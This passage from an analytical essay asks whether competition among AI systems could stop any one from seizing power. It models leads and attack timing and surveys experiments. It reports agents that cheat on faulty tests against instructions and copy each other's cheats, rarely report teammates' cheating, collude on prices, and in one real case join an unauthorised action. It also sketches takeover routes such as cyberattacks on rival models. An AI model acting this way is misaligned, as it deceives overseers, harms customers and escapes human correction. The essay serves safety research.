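One of Duettmann's examples is seL4, the core of a secure operating system. It gives each component access only to the parts of the computer it needs, so an intruder who takes over one component can't reach the rest. Mathematical proofs show that this separation holds. Autonomous systems protected by seL4 withstood a challenge from DARPA, the US military's research agency. Duettmann also describes AI agents that can read one another's code. If they could verify how others would respond, they might cooperate where the risk of betrayal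 would otherwise stop them. A world protected in these ways might be safe, but much of the correction would come from deliberate design.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest, in a draft on what they call the polarity problem, that several superintelligent systems would probably be safer for humans than one. If each new system had a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single system would give humanity a 10% chance of a good result. In a large population of systems, about a tenth would be on humanity's side, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. A commenter on Duettmann's essay similarly argues that people too weak to defeat either of two superintelligent systems might still decide which of them won.

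This reasoning depends on how many allies humans would need. Suppose there were ten systems, each with an independent 10% chance of sharing human values. The chance that at least one did would be 65%, so if one ally were enough, ten systems would be much safer than one. But if humans needed a majority, they would do far better with a single system, because the chance that at least six of the ten shared human values would be only about 1 in 7,000. If each system's chance were 70%, a majority would share human values about 85% of the time, and ten systems would be safer than one even by that standard.

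Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein acknowledge that many AI systems could fight one another for a long time, with humans as casualties. If such wars were likely enough, gambling on a single system could be safer, though they tentatively judge that it would not be.

### Why no animal has taken over

Beren Millidge has developed the ecological version of the argument in the most detail. He points out that many kinds of plankton coexist in water that is much the same everywhere, even though they compete fiercely for light and we might expect one superior kind to have eliminated the rest. He asks why evolution has not produced an "uber-animal" that kills all its competitors, and whether the same reasons would apply to AI.

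Several checks tend to keep any one species from dominating. Improvements have diminishing returns, so each one tends to help less than the one before. Every organism also has a limited energy budget, and energy spent on armour is not available for speed, so no organism can be the best at everything. A successful species also creates niches for others, for example by providing food or shelter. Other species gain more from evolving to exploit or resist a common species than a rare one, an effect called negative frequency dependence. These checks apply to most of nature more than to humans, who escaped many of them.

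Millidge regards coalitions as the strategic version of frequency dependence. When one actor starts to take over, the others can see this and combine against it. He illustrates this with strategy games such as *Civilization*, in which more land brings more cities, science and soldiers, which bring more land. A skilled player facing the computer eventually becomes unstoppable, but when several people play each other, they usually form alliances against whoever is ahead. A leader can be stronger than any other player but not stronger than all of them together.

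Uniting against a leader is easier in games than in reality, as Millidge partly accepts. Players can communicate instantly and mostly care only about winning. States have often failed to unite, even against a leader as dangerous as Qin.

### How a leader could break away

Millidge thinks an AI system could escape a coalition if it could improve itself fast enough to double its capability in much less time than its lead over its rivals. He doubts this will happen in a close race, because training a new model typically takes three to six months, and chips and power plants take months or years to build. Returns also seem to diminish, since developers have had to keep multiplying the resources they use to get steady improvements. But he allows that future systems might learn new skills without retraining, which would remove one of these delays.

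The leader would also have to turn its intelligence into power before the others caught up. Millidge thinks winning elections or earning enough money to buy up the world's chips would take too long if the lead were only a few months. A cyberattack that deleted rivals' models, or planted small errors that subtly degraded them, could be much faster. He thinks defenders generally have the advantage in cybersecurity, but suspects that a superintelligent attacker would be very capable.

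Millidge gives two conditions for containment, enough aligned systems and no great advantage for attackers. He also says that lasting cooperation among AI systems requires roughly equal power, opportunities to gain from trade, ways to detect cheating, and memories long enough for a bad reputation to matter.

He also describes a limit on human empires that may not apply to AI. A pharaoh who sent a general to conquer new land had to worry that the general would seize the throne and that officials would keep the taxes. An AI system could send a copy of itself with the same goals and stay in constant contact with it. AI systems might also merge. Millidge therefore thinks a world of many AIs could eventually become a singleton, which would probably be permanent. He expects several competing systems in the medium term, but has little confidence in that prediction.

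If he is right about the medium term, people would have more than one chance to get alignment right. He argues that researchers in 2015, having seen nothing like GPT-4, a 2023 language model, would almost certainly have failed to align it. Researchers instead learned from its predecessors. If many systems are similarly strong, a flaw in the first very powerful one need not be decisive. But the same balance of power would stop a well-aligned AI from removing dangerous competitors.

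### The argument in five premises

The different versions of the argument have a common structure:

1. Several AI systems stay close in power.
2. The others notice when one of them tries to seize power.
3. They oppose it instead of joining it or standing aside.
4. They win before it is too late.
5. Humans are protected by the result.

The argument works only if all five premises hold. If each had an 80% chance of being true, given the ones before it, all five would hold only about a third of the time. For a 90% chance that all five hold, each would need about a 98% chance. If a premise failed, disaster wouldn't always follow, because the power-seeking system might make a mistake or people might shut it down themselves.

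The later premises depend largely on how AI agents treat one another, which researchers have begun to test. The first premise is easier to examine with arithmetic.

### How large a lead is too large?

Suppose that the strength of every AI system doubles every T months and that the leader is L months ahead. The leader is then 2^(L/T) times as strong as each rival. A lead that means little when progress is slow can be overwhelming when it is fast:

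| Time for strength to double | Leader's advantage with a 3-month lead | Leader's advantage with a 6-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.4 times | 2 times |
| 3 months | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.5 months | 4 times | 16 times |
| 1 month | 8 times | 64 times |

If four equal rivals can add their strengths together, they can match a leader four times as strong as each of them. If the leader is three months ahead, they lose once the doubling time falls below 1.5 months. Adding more rivals helps little, because doubling the size of the coalition makes up for only one extra doubling by the leader. Eight rivals could hold out until the doubling time fell below one month.

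Altman's comparison therefore overstates the advantage an AI system would need to defeat its rivals. For a three-month lead to make a system a billion times as strong as a rival, its strength would have to double about every three days. But it could defeat four rivals once it was more than four times as strong as each of them.

The calculation assumes that a single number can represent strength, that the stronger side always wins, and that rivals lose no strength when they combine. If poor coordination halved the combined strength of four rivals, they would lose once the doubling time fell below three months instead of 1.5 months.

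It also assumes that everyone improves at the same rate. Suppose every system's strength doubles every six months and the leader starts three months ahead, which makes it 1.4 times as strong as each rival. The leader then finds a way to double every month, while the others continue as before. After two months, it is about 4.5 times as strong as each of them, enough to defeat all four. But if returns diminish and the leader slows down first, its rivals will catch up.

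### How close are today's systems?

The strongest publicly available models come from different companies and are close in capability. Epoch AI, a research group, combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 169 in October 2026, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon had 166. Earlier in the year, Epoch AI found that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average 8 points and about four months behind the leaders. At that rate, Google was roughly six weeks behind.

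The order can change quickly. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported a score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. By the same rough conversion, that is about two and a half months ahead of October's best scores.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a different index and calculated how long ago a proprietary model had first reached each open-weight model's score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

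*How far behind are open models?* found that open models lag by four to six months on public tests but by eight to ten months on tests whose questions are secret. Developers may be preparing their models for the public tests, which would make the lag on those tests look too small.

The gap in cybersecurity matters most if a cyberattack is the fastest way to eliminate rivals. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, estimated that recent open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was still more than half a year behind. Even so, Bogaart and colleagues describe a test in which that model, GLM 5.3, used security fixes that had not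 yet reached users to build working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

These gaps support the first premise for now, unless strength is doubling very quickly. Nobody has measured how long an AI system's ability to win a conflict takes to double, and test scores can't be used to calculate it. Bogaart and colleagues report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter is doubling every nine months. If strength grew only that fast, a three-month lead would make the leader 1.26 times as strong as each rival.

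Similar models can still have very different resources. About 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. If strength is proportional to computing capacity and doubles roughly once a month, that sevenfold difference is equivalent to a three-month lead. American companies split the US share, so no single AI system has all of it.

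The published comparisons also cover only models available outside the companies. Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A power grab could begin with a private model, and outsiders don't know how far apart the companies' private models are.

### When a small lead is enough

Strength may matter less than timing. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein compare the time the leading AI system needs to prepare an attack with the time a rival needs to prepare a defence. The rival starts later because it reaches the necessary level of capability later. In their simplest model, the leader wins if

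attack time < lag + defence time

For example, a rival that is 15 days behind and needs 3 days to prepare its defence will be ready on day 18, so it survives an attack that takes 30 days to prepare. If it is 60 days behind and the attack takes 6 days, it loses long before it can begin to defend itself. So if lags last months but attacks and defences take only days, one system will probably eliminate the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the probability at 92% or more in one such example.

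By this measure, a three-month lead could be decisive even if it made the leader only slightly stronger, because any attack that took less than three months to prepare would succeed. But the model assumes that a rival can't start preparing its defenses until it reaches the leader's level, whereas companies already protect their systems and can use weaker AI to find security flaws. The model also leaves out bargaining.

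How long a defence takes depends partly on spending. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein cite work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe on why attackers may have the advantage when both sides invest little. If a system has many security flaws and each side can find only one, they will probably find different ones, so the attacker will get in. A defender that invests enough to find and fix nearly all the flaws leaves the attacker little to exploit.

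More rivals would also make an attack less attractive, because the leader would have to defeat all of them to gain full control. Uncertainty about who is ahead discourages attack too, because an AI system that might be in second place without knowing it risks being destroyed while it prepares, and so has more reason to defend itself. Secrecy about private models makes it harder for outsiders to see a dangerous lead, but it could make the leader less willing to use that lead to attack.

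## Do the conditions that check dominance hold for AI systems?

Even if no AI system gets far ahead, its rivals may fail to contain it. In nature, markets and politics, checks on dominance depended on conditions that were sometimes missing:

| Condition | Where it held | Where it didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies adapt as fast as the dominant actor | Microbes can evolve resistance to a drug within a few years | Large animals evolved too slowly to escape human hunters |
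| Growth brings diminishing returns | No Amazonian tree competes well on every soil | Windows became more useful as more people used it |
| Rivals differ from one another | TikTok could compete with Facebook without knowing who a person's friends were | The companies that replaced Standard Oil had the same shareholders |
| The dominant actor depends on others | Napoleon's allies supplied half his army and later changed sides | Qin raised its army from its own people |
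| The damage is reversible | Water plants returned to Wisconsin lakes after crayfish declined | Most of Moorea's native tree snails never returned to the wild |
| An outside authority can act | A government lawsuit led to the break-up of AT&T | Nobody stood above the European powers that divided Africa |

### Can rivals adapt fast enough?

Rival AI systems can probably keep pace with one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) points out that developers can quickly retrain an AI system or rewrite its software, and that AI agents can pass on large amounts of information almost instantly. Competition can also speed up learning. In one experiment the paper describes, AI agents playing hide and seek kept countering each other's tactics, and learned to use tools and work together without being taught to.

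But this kind of contest makes both sides more capable. Two AI systems could hold each other in check while both become much harder for people to control.

Human institutions adapt far more slowly than AI systems. The US government's case against Meta took five years to reach a ruling. In that time, an AI developer releasing a model every three to six months could produce 10 to 20 generations. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) warns that regulators may fall behind in this way. So the condition seems to hold between AI systems that start out close, but not between AI systems and the people who oversee them.

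### Does growth bring diminishing returns?

Beren Millidge's point about diminishing returns applies to making a model more capable, which takes ever larger amounts of computing power, but not to making more copies of the model. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train. With a million users, the training costs $1,000 per user, but with 100 million users it costs $10. The cost of training human experts can't be spread this way, because each new doctor or engineer needs years of training.

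Hammond and colleagues expect these costs to keep the number of leading developers small, though they note that newer companies, such as DeepSeek in China, had recently built competitive models more cheaply. Followers can learn from a leader's work, which helps explain why the best open-weight models are only months behind. Diminishing returns may stop one system from becoming far more capable than its rivals, but they do little to stop it from running in far more copies.

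### How different are the rivals?

A thousand AI agents may be copies of only a few models. If so, they are likely to share flaws. Suppose five AI monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions. If their mistakes are independent, only one dangerous action in 100,000 will get past all five. If they are identical copies that always make the same mistakes, one in ten will, the same as with a single monitor.

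Using models from different companies is a weaker check than we might hope. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate language models tend to make similar mistakes, and that this also affects how they judge other models' work. Similar training data may be one reason. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes earlier research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models can disagree about individual cases.

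Uniformity does create one check. A widely used model is an attractive target because one attack can spread through many agents, much as viruses spread fastest through the most common bacteria. Hammond and colleagues describe research by Gu and colleagues in which a single malicious image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million AI agents. If every compromised agent compromised one more in each round, 20 rounds would be enough to reach a million. But an attacker who takes control of those agents acquires their power rather than removing it.

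### What do AI systems still need from people?

For now, AI systems depend heavily on people. They run on chips from a few factories, in data centres that people build, supply with electricity and can disconnect. A power-seeking system that lost access to these would have trouble replacing them, since new factories and power plants take years to build. This dependence may be the best reason to expect that people could stop such a system today.

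An AI system's dependence on suppliers checks its power only if they are willing to withhold what it needs. A data centre's owner earns money by keeping AI systems running and may not know that one of them is seeking power. If one owner refuses to host a system, another can accept the business, just as one state can leave others to resist a dominant power. AI systems will also depend less on people if they and robots take over the work of making chips and maintaining power plants.

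### Can people undo the damage or step in?

People can reverse only some kinds of damage. A company can restore deleted files from a backup or replace a faulty model with an earlier version, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded or bring back people killed in an attack. A successful takeover by an AI system would be especially hard to reverse, because the system could prevent people from correcting it.

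Within a country, AI companies are subject to an outside authority, as AT&T was. Courts can fine them and governments can restrict what they sell. AI developers in different countries are closer to the position of rival states, because nobody above them can enforce an agreement. Governments may also hesitate to restrain their own companies if they fear that another country will pull ahead. An authority can check a power-seeking AI system only while the authority remains independent of that system, which becomes harder if officials rely on AI to advise them and carry out their decisions.

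### Do AI agents oppose misconduct or copy it?

Containment also requires AI systems to oppose a power-seeking system rather than join it. Nobody can safely test this with a real attempt to seize power, but researchers have studied how AI agents respond when others break smaller rules.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests of their code was wrong, so correct code would fail it. An agent could report the fault or cheat by writing code that produced the wrong answer needed to pass. The instructions forbade cheating.

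When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds, with a shared record of their teammates' code in which an automatic check labelled each entry accepted or rejected. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third had cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, apparently because they were told in the instructions that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

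Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code from six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent in each network cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Copying may not explain the whole gap, because Vaid controlled only the planted agents, and an agent and its neighbours may have cheated for the same reasons. On another problem, nobody in the networks followed the planted cheater's example.

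Both of these comparisons used only GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in the experiments, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in work by Hu and colleagues that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

Catching the cheats did not stop cheating from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but about a third of the agents that then saw those cheats still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better if they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the earlier cheat was unlabeled in the record, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted.

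Agents might similarly treat a power grab as permissible once it seems to have succeeded. But in these experiments, copying a cheat helped an agent finish its task and harmed no other agent. An AI system might be much less willing to help a rival that could later shut it down.

An honest example can spread as well. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, gave similar impossible problems to 420 teams, each with three agents running the same model. A fourth teammate, controlled by the researchers, admitted cheating, said it had reported the fault, or stayed silent. When it admitted cheating, 66% of agents cheated, compared with 56% when it said it had reported the fault and 63% when it stayed silent. Results varied widely between models. Four of the seven almost always cheated or never did, while the three figures for DeepSeek agents were 98%,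 45% and 78%.

Ozer and colleagues also recorded whether agents told the user about the teammate that admitted cheating. The two Claude models disclosed it in 87% to 97% of their reports, but the other five models did so in at most 20%. Telling agents that a human auditor would read the team chat made no reliable difference. So some AI agents report misconduct without being asked, but whether they do depends heavily on the model.

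Even when agents report misconduct, they may be unable to stop it. Vaid describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents reported a cheat to their group but could not prevent others from using it. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises an August 2026 investigation by the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research into a real case in which many agents joined an unauthorised action. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence, at the time of writing, that any of those agents tried to report or stop the others.

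### Will competing AI systems collude?

AI systems that ought to compete may instead cooperate at other people's expense, as firms in a cartel do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had AI agents sell competing products over many rounds. Nobody told the agents to collude, but those instructed to care about long-term profit often kept prices high:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
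|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to data | 7% |
| One larger and one smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding competitors eventually broke up the collusion, though prices were higher with three sellers than with two. Differences in patience or information also weakened it, but a difference in model size didn't, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed.

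*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) tested whether mixing models from different companies helps competition. Four AI sellers set prices for 200 rounds without communicating. Lee measured their profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is the monopoly profit. Four Claude sellers averaged 79%, four Gemini sellers 72% and four DeepSeek sellers 24%. Four GPT sellers scored below zero because their prices had drifted so high that they lost business, so customers didn't benefit from the low profits.

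Two Claude and two Gemini sellers together reached 92%, more than either model did on its own. With one seller from each of the four companies, the average was 2%. This drop is weak evidence that diversity helps, because it was no longer statistically significant once Lee corrected for having tested seven mixed markets. Across all the markets, mixing models made no clear difference. Lee used each company's cheapest model with little or no reasoning, so stronger models may behave differently.

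How a company sets up its AI agent can also affect whether the agent competes on price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) found that agents could keep prices high when they chose a new price every round after seeing their rivals' past prices. Agents that worked from summaries of their own profits and updated their pricing plans only occasionally moved towards competitive prices. *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents with optimised instructions colluded more steadily, and continued to do so in markets they had not seen before.

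The ability to cooperate without communicating could help AI systems unite against one that seeks power, but it could also help them unite against people. The customers in these simulated markets could not bargain with the sellers, so they paid higher prices when the sellers cooperated.

### Would competition favour dangerous AI systems?

Humans could be bystanders to competition among AI systems even if no single system dominates, much as whales were bystanders to competition among whaling fleets. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection is likely to make this happen. Selection requires that individuals vary, that new ones resemble earlier ones, and that some kinds spread faster than others, none of which requires genes. AI systems differ from one another, developers base new models on old ones, and people copy the most successful systems.

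Hendrycks expects selection to favour AI systems that spread at people's expense, whether or not anyone intends it. For example, a company might tell its AI agent never to break the law, while a competitor tells its agent only to avoid getting caught. The second agent has more options, so it may earn more, and other companies may copy it. Systems that are hard to switch off are also more likely to stay in use.

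A small advantage in copying would be enough for one group of AI agents to outnumber the rest without attacking them. Suppose 1% of agents ignore a burdensome safety rule, and the ratio of these agents to those that obey it rises by 10% with each round of copying. After about 48 rounds, half of all agents will ignore the rule. If each round takes a month, this will take about four years.

One objection to Hendrycks's argument is that people select which AI systems succeed, and they could favour honest and obedient ones because customers don't want an assistant that lies to them and companies want to avoid lawsuits. Hendrycks replies that people can select only for what they notice, and a system that merely seems honest may sell just as well. He also accepts that coordination among companies and governments could prevent the competition that drives selection. His argument is therefore strongest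 where misconduct is profitable and hard to detect.

Cooperative strategies can also succeed under competition. Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which populations of AI agents played a game that rewarded mutual help, and later generations inherited successful strategies. Claude agents cooperated about 80–90% of the time throughout, GPT-4 agents started at about 70% and declined, and Gemini agents often fell below 60%. Selection preserved cooperation among the Claude agents but did not create much where it was lacking.

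But AI systems could cooperate with one another without helping humans. On Christmas Island, cooperation between ants and scale insects was a disaster for the native crabs. For selection to protect people, treating people well would have to give AI systems an advantage.

### Losing power without a takeover

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system trying to seize it. They think economies and governments serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and most customers get their money by working. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and even a dictator has to worry that the army will refuse an order.

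AI could remove these needs one at a time. A company that replaces its workers with cheaper AI systems can undercut one that doesn't. As people come to expect automation, they have less reason to spend years learning a skill, which makes the next replacement easier. Governments could then collect most of their taxes from AI companies and use AI for policing and defence. People might still vote and protest, but a government that no longer needed their work or money would have less reason to respond.

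Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live mainly on oil revenue and often give their citizens little say. The comparison is useful but doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway was a democracy before it became a major oil exporter and has remained one, though it still taxes its citizens heavily. Institutions that are already strong may survive when a state stops depending on its citizens economically.

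Culture could change in a similar way. Harmful beliefs have always needed living people to spread them, which limited how destructive they could become. If AI systems produce and pass on much of what people read and watch, harmful beliefs could keep spreading without that limit.

The economy, culture and government might also fail to correct one another. Suppose AI replaces most workers and the government supports everyone with payments. The payments would relieve poverty in the short term, but people would then depend on the government for their income, and it would no longer need their taxes. Companies could also use their wealth to influence the rules.

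In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay comfortable but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In the worse one, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until some people can no longer afford necessities. The loss could be permanent, because people would need the influence they had lost in order to win it back.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such accounts assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalled while companies still needed human workers, people would keep much of their bargaining power. The process these accounts describe has no single event that would prompt a rival AI system to intervene. If each AI system simply serves its owner well, there may be no power-seeking system for the others to oppose, so rivalry offers little protection against this kind of loss.

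### Are people really bystanders?

People have advantages that native snails, whales and colonised peoples lacked. People build the AI systems, own the hardware and write the laws, and they can retrain a system or refuse to use it. They could also side with one system against another, as Siam used the rivalry between Britain and France to stay independent.

Competition can discourage people from using these advantages. Suppose two companies each earn a 5% profit on their sales, and careful human oversight would cost 10% of sales. If only one company pays for it, that company will lose money. But if a law makes both pay, both can raise their prices and stay in business. Owning the hardware therefore gives people as a group more power than it gives any one owner acting alone.

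The owners' interests may also differ from everyone else's. A few companies could keep full control of their AI systems while most people lose their jobs and political influence. Hammond and colleagues point out that AI systems that faithfully serve different people can still conflict if those people do.

People can check one AI system's power by siding with another only while they have something the other system needs. They can now offer chips, electricity and legal permission to operate, but they will lose this leverage if AI systems can provide these for themselves. That could happen gradually, without anyone deciding that it should.

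### What would make rivalry a better check?

More independent designs would make it less likely that one flaw affects every system. Developers could use different training data and methods, and companies could avoid relying on copies of one model to monitor each other. But if training a leading model costs $1 billion, training five independent models would cost $4 billion more than training one, and each would need its own safety tests. Having more developers would also raise the chance that one of them makes a serious mistake. Sharing safety research would reduce that danger but could lead every developer to adopt the same flawed method.

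Better monitoring could help agents respond before misconduct spreads. Vaid suggests running hidden tests on an agent's work and making sure warnings reach the other agents before the work is accepted. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying AI agents a bounty when an overseer verifies the collusion they report, and using observers that earn nothing from the market they watch.

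Monitoring uses computing power, reduces privacy, and produces false alarms. Suppose 100 of a million actions are dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of those but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 99 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. Someone has to check them all, and if another AI system does the checking, it may make the same mistakes as the monitor.

Enforceable rules have the best experimental support, though only in a simple setting. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs of AI sellers that decided how much to produce of several goods and could collude by dividing the market. Without rules, severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs. A written ban made no reliable difference. When software checked public market data for evidence of collusion and imposed penalties from a published list, the rate of severe collusion fell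 to 5.6%.

Enforcing rules in the real world would be harder, because a powerful AI system could hide evidence, move to another country or influence the enforcer. Strict rules might also be so expensive to follow that small developers would give up, leaving fewer independent rivals. An authority strong enough to restrain the leading AI systems would itself hold concentrated power, so courts and voters would need ways to restrain it. Other countries would also need similar rules, and checking compliance would require inspections that rival states have often been unwilling to accept.
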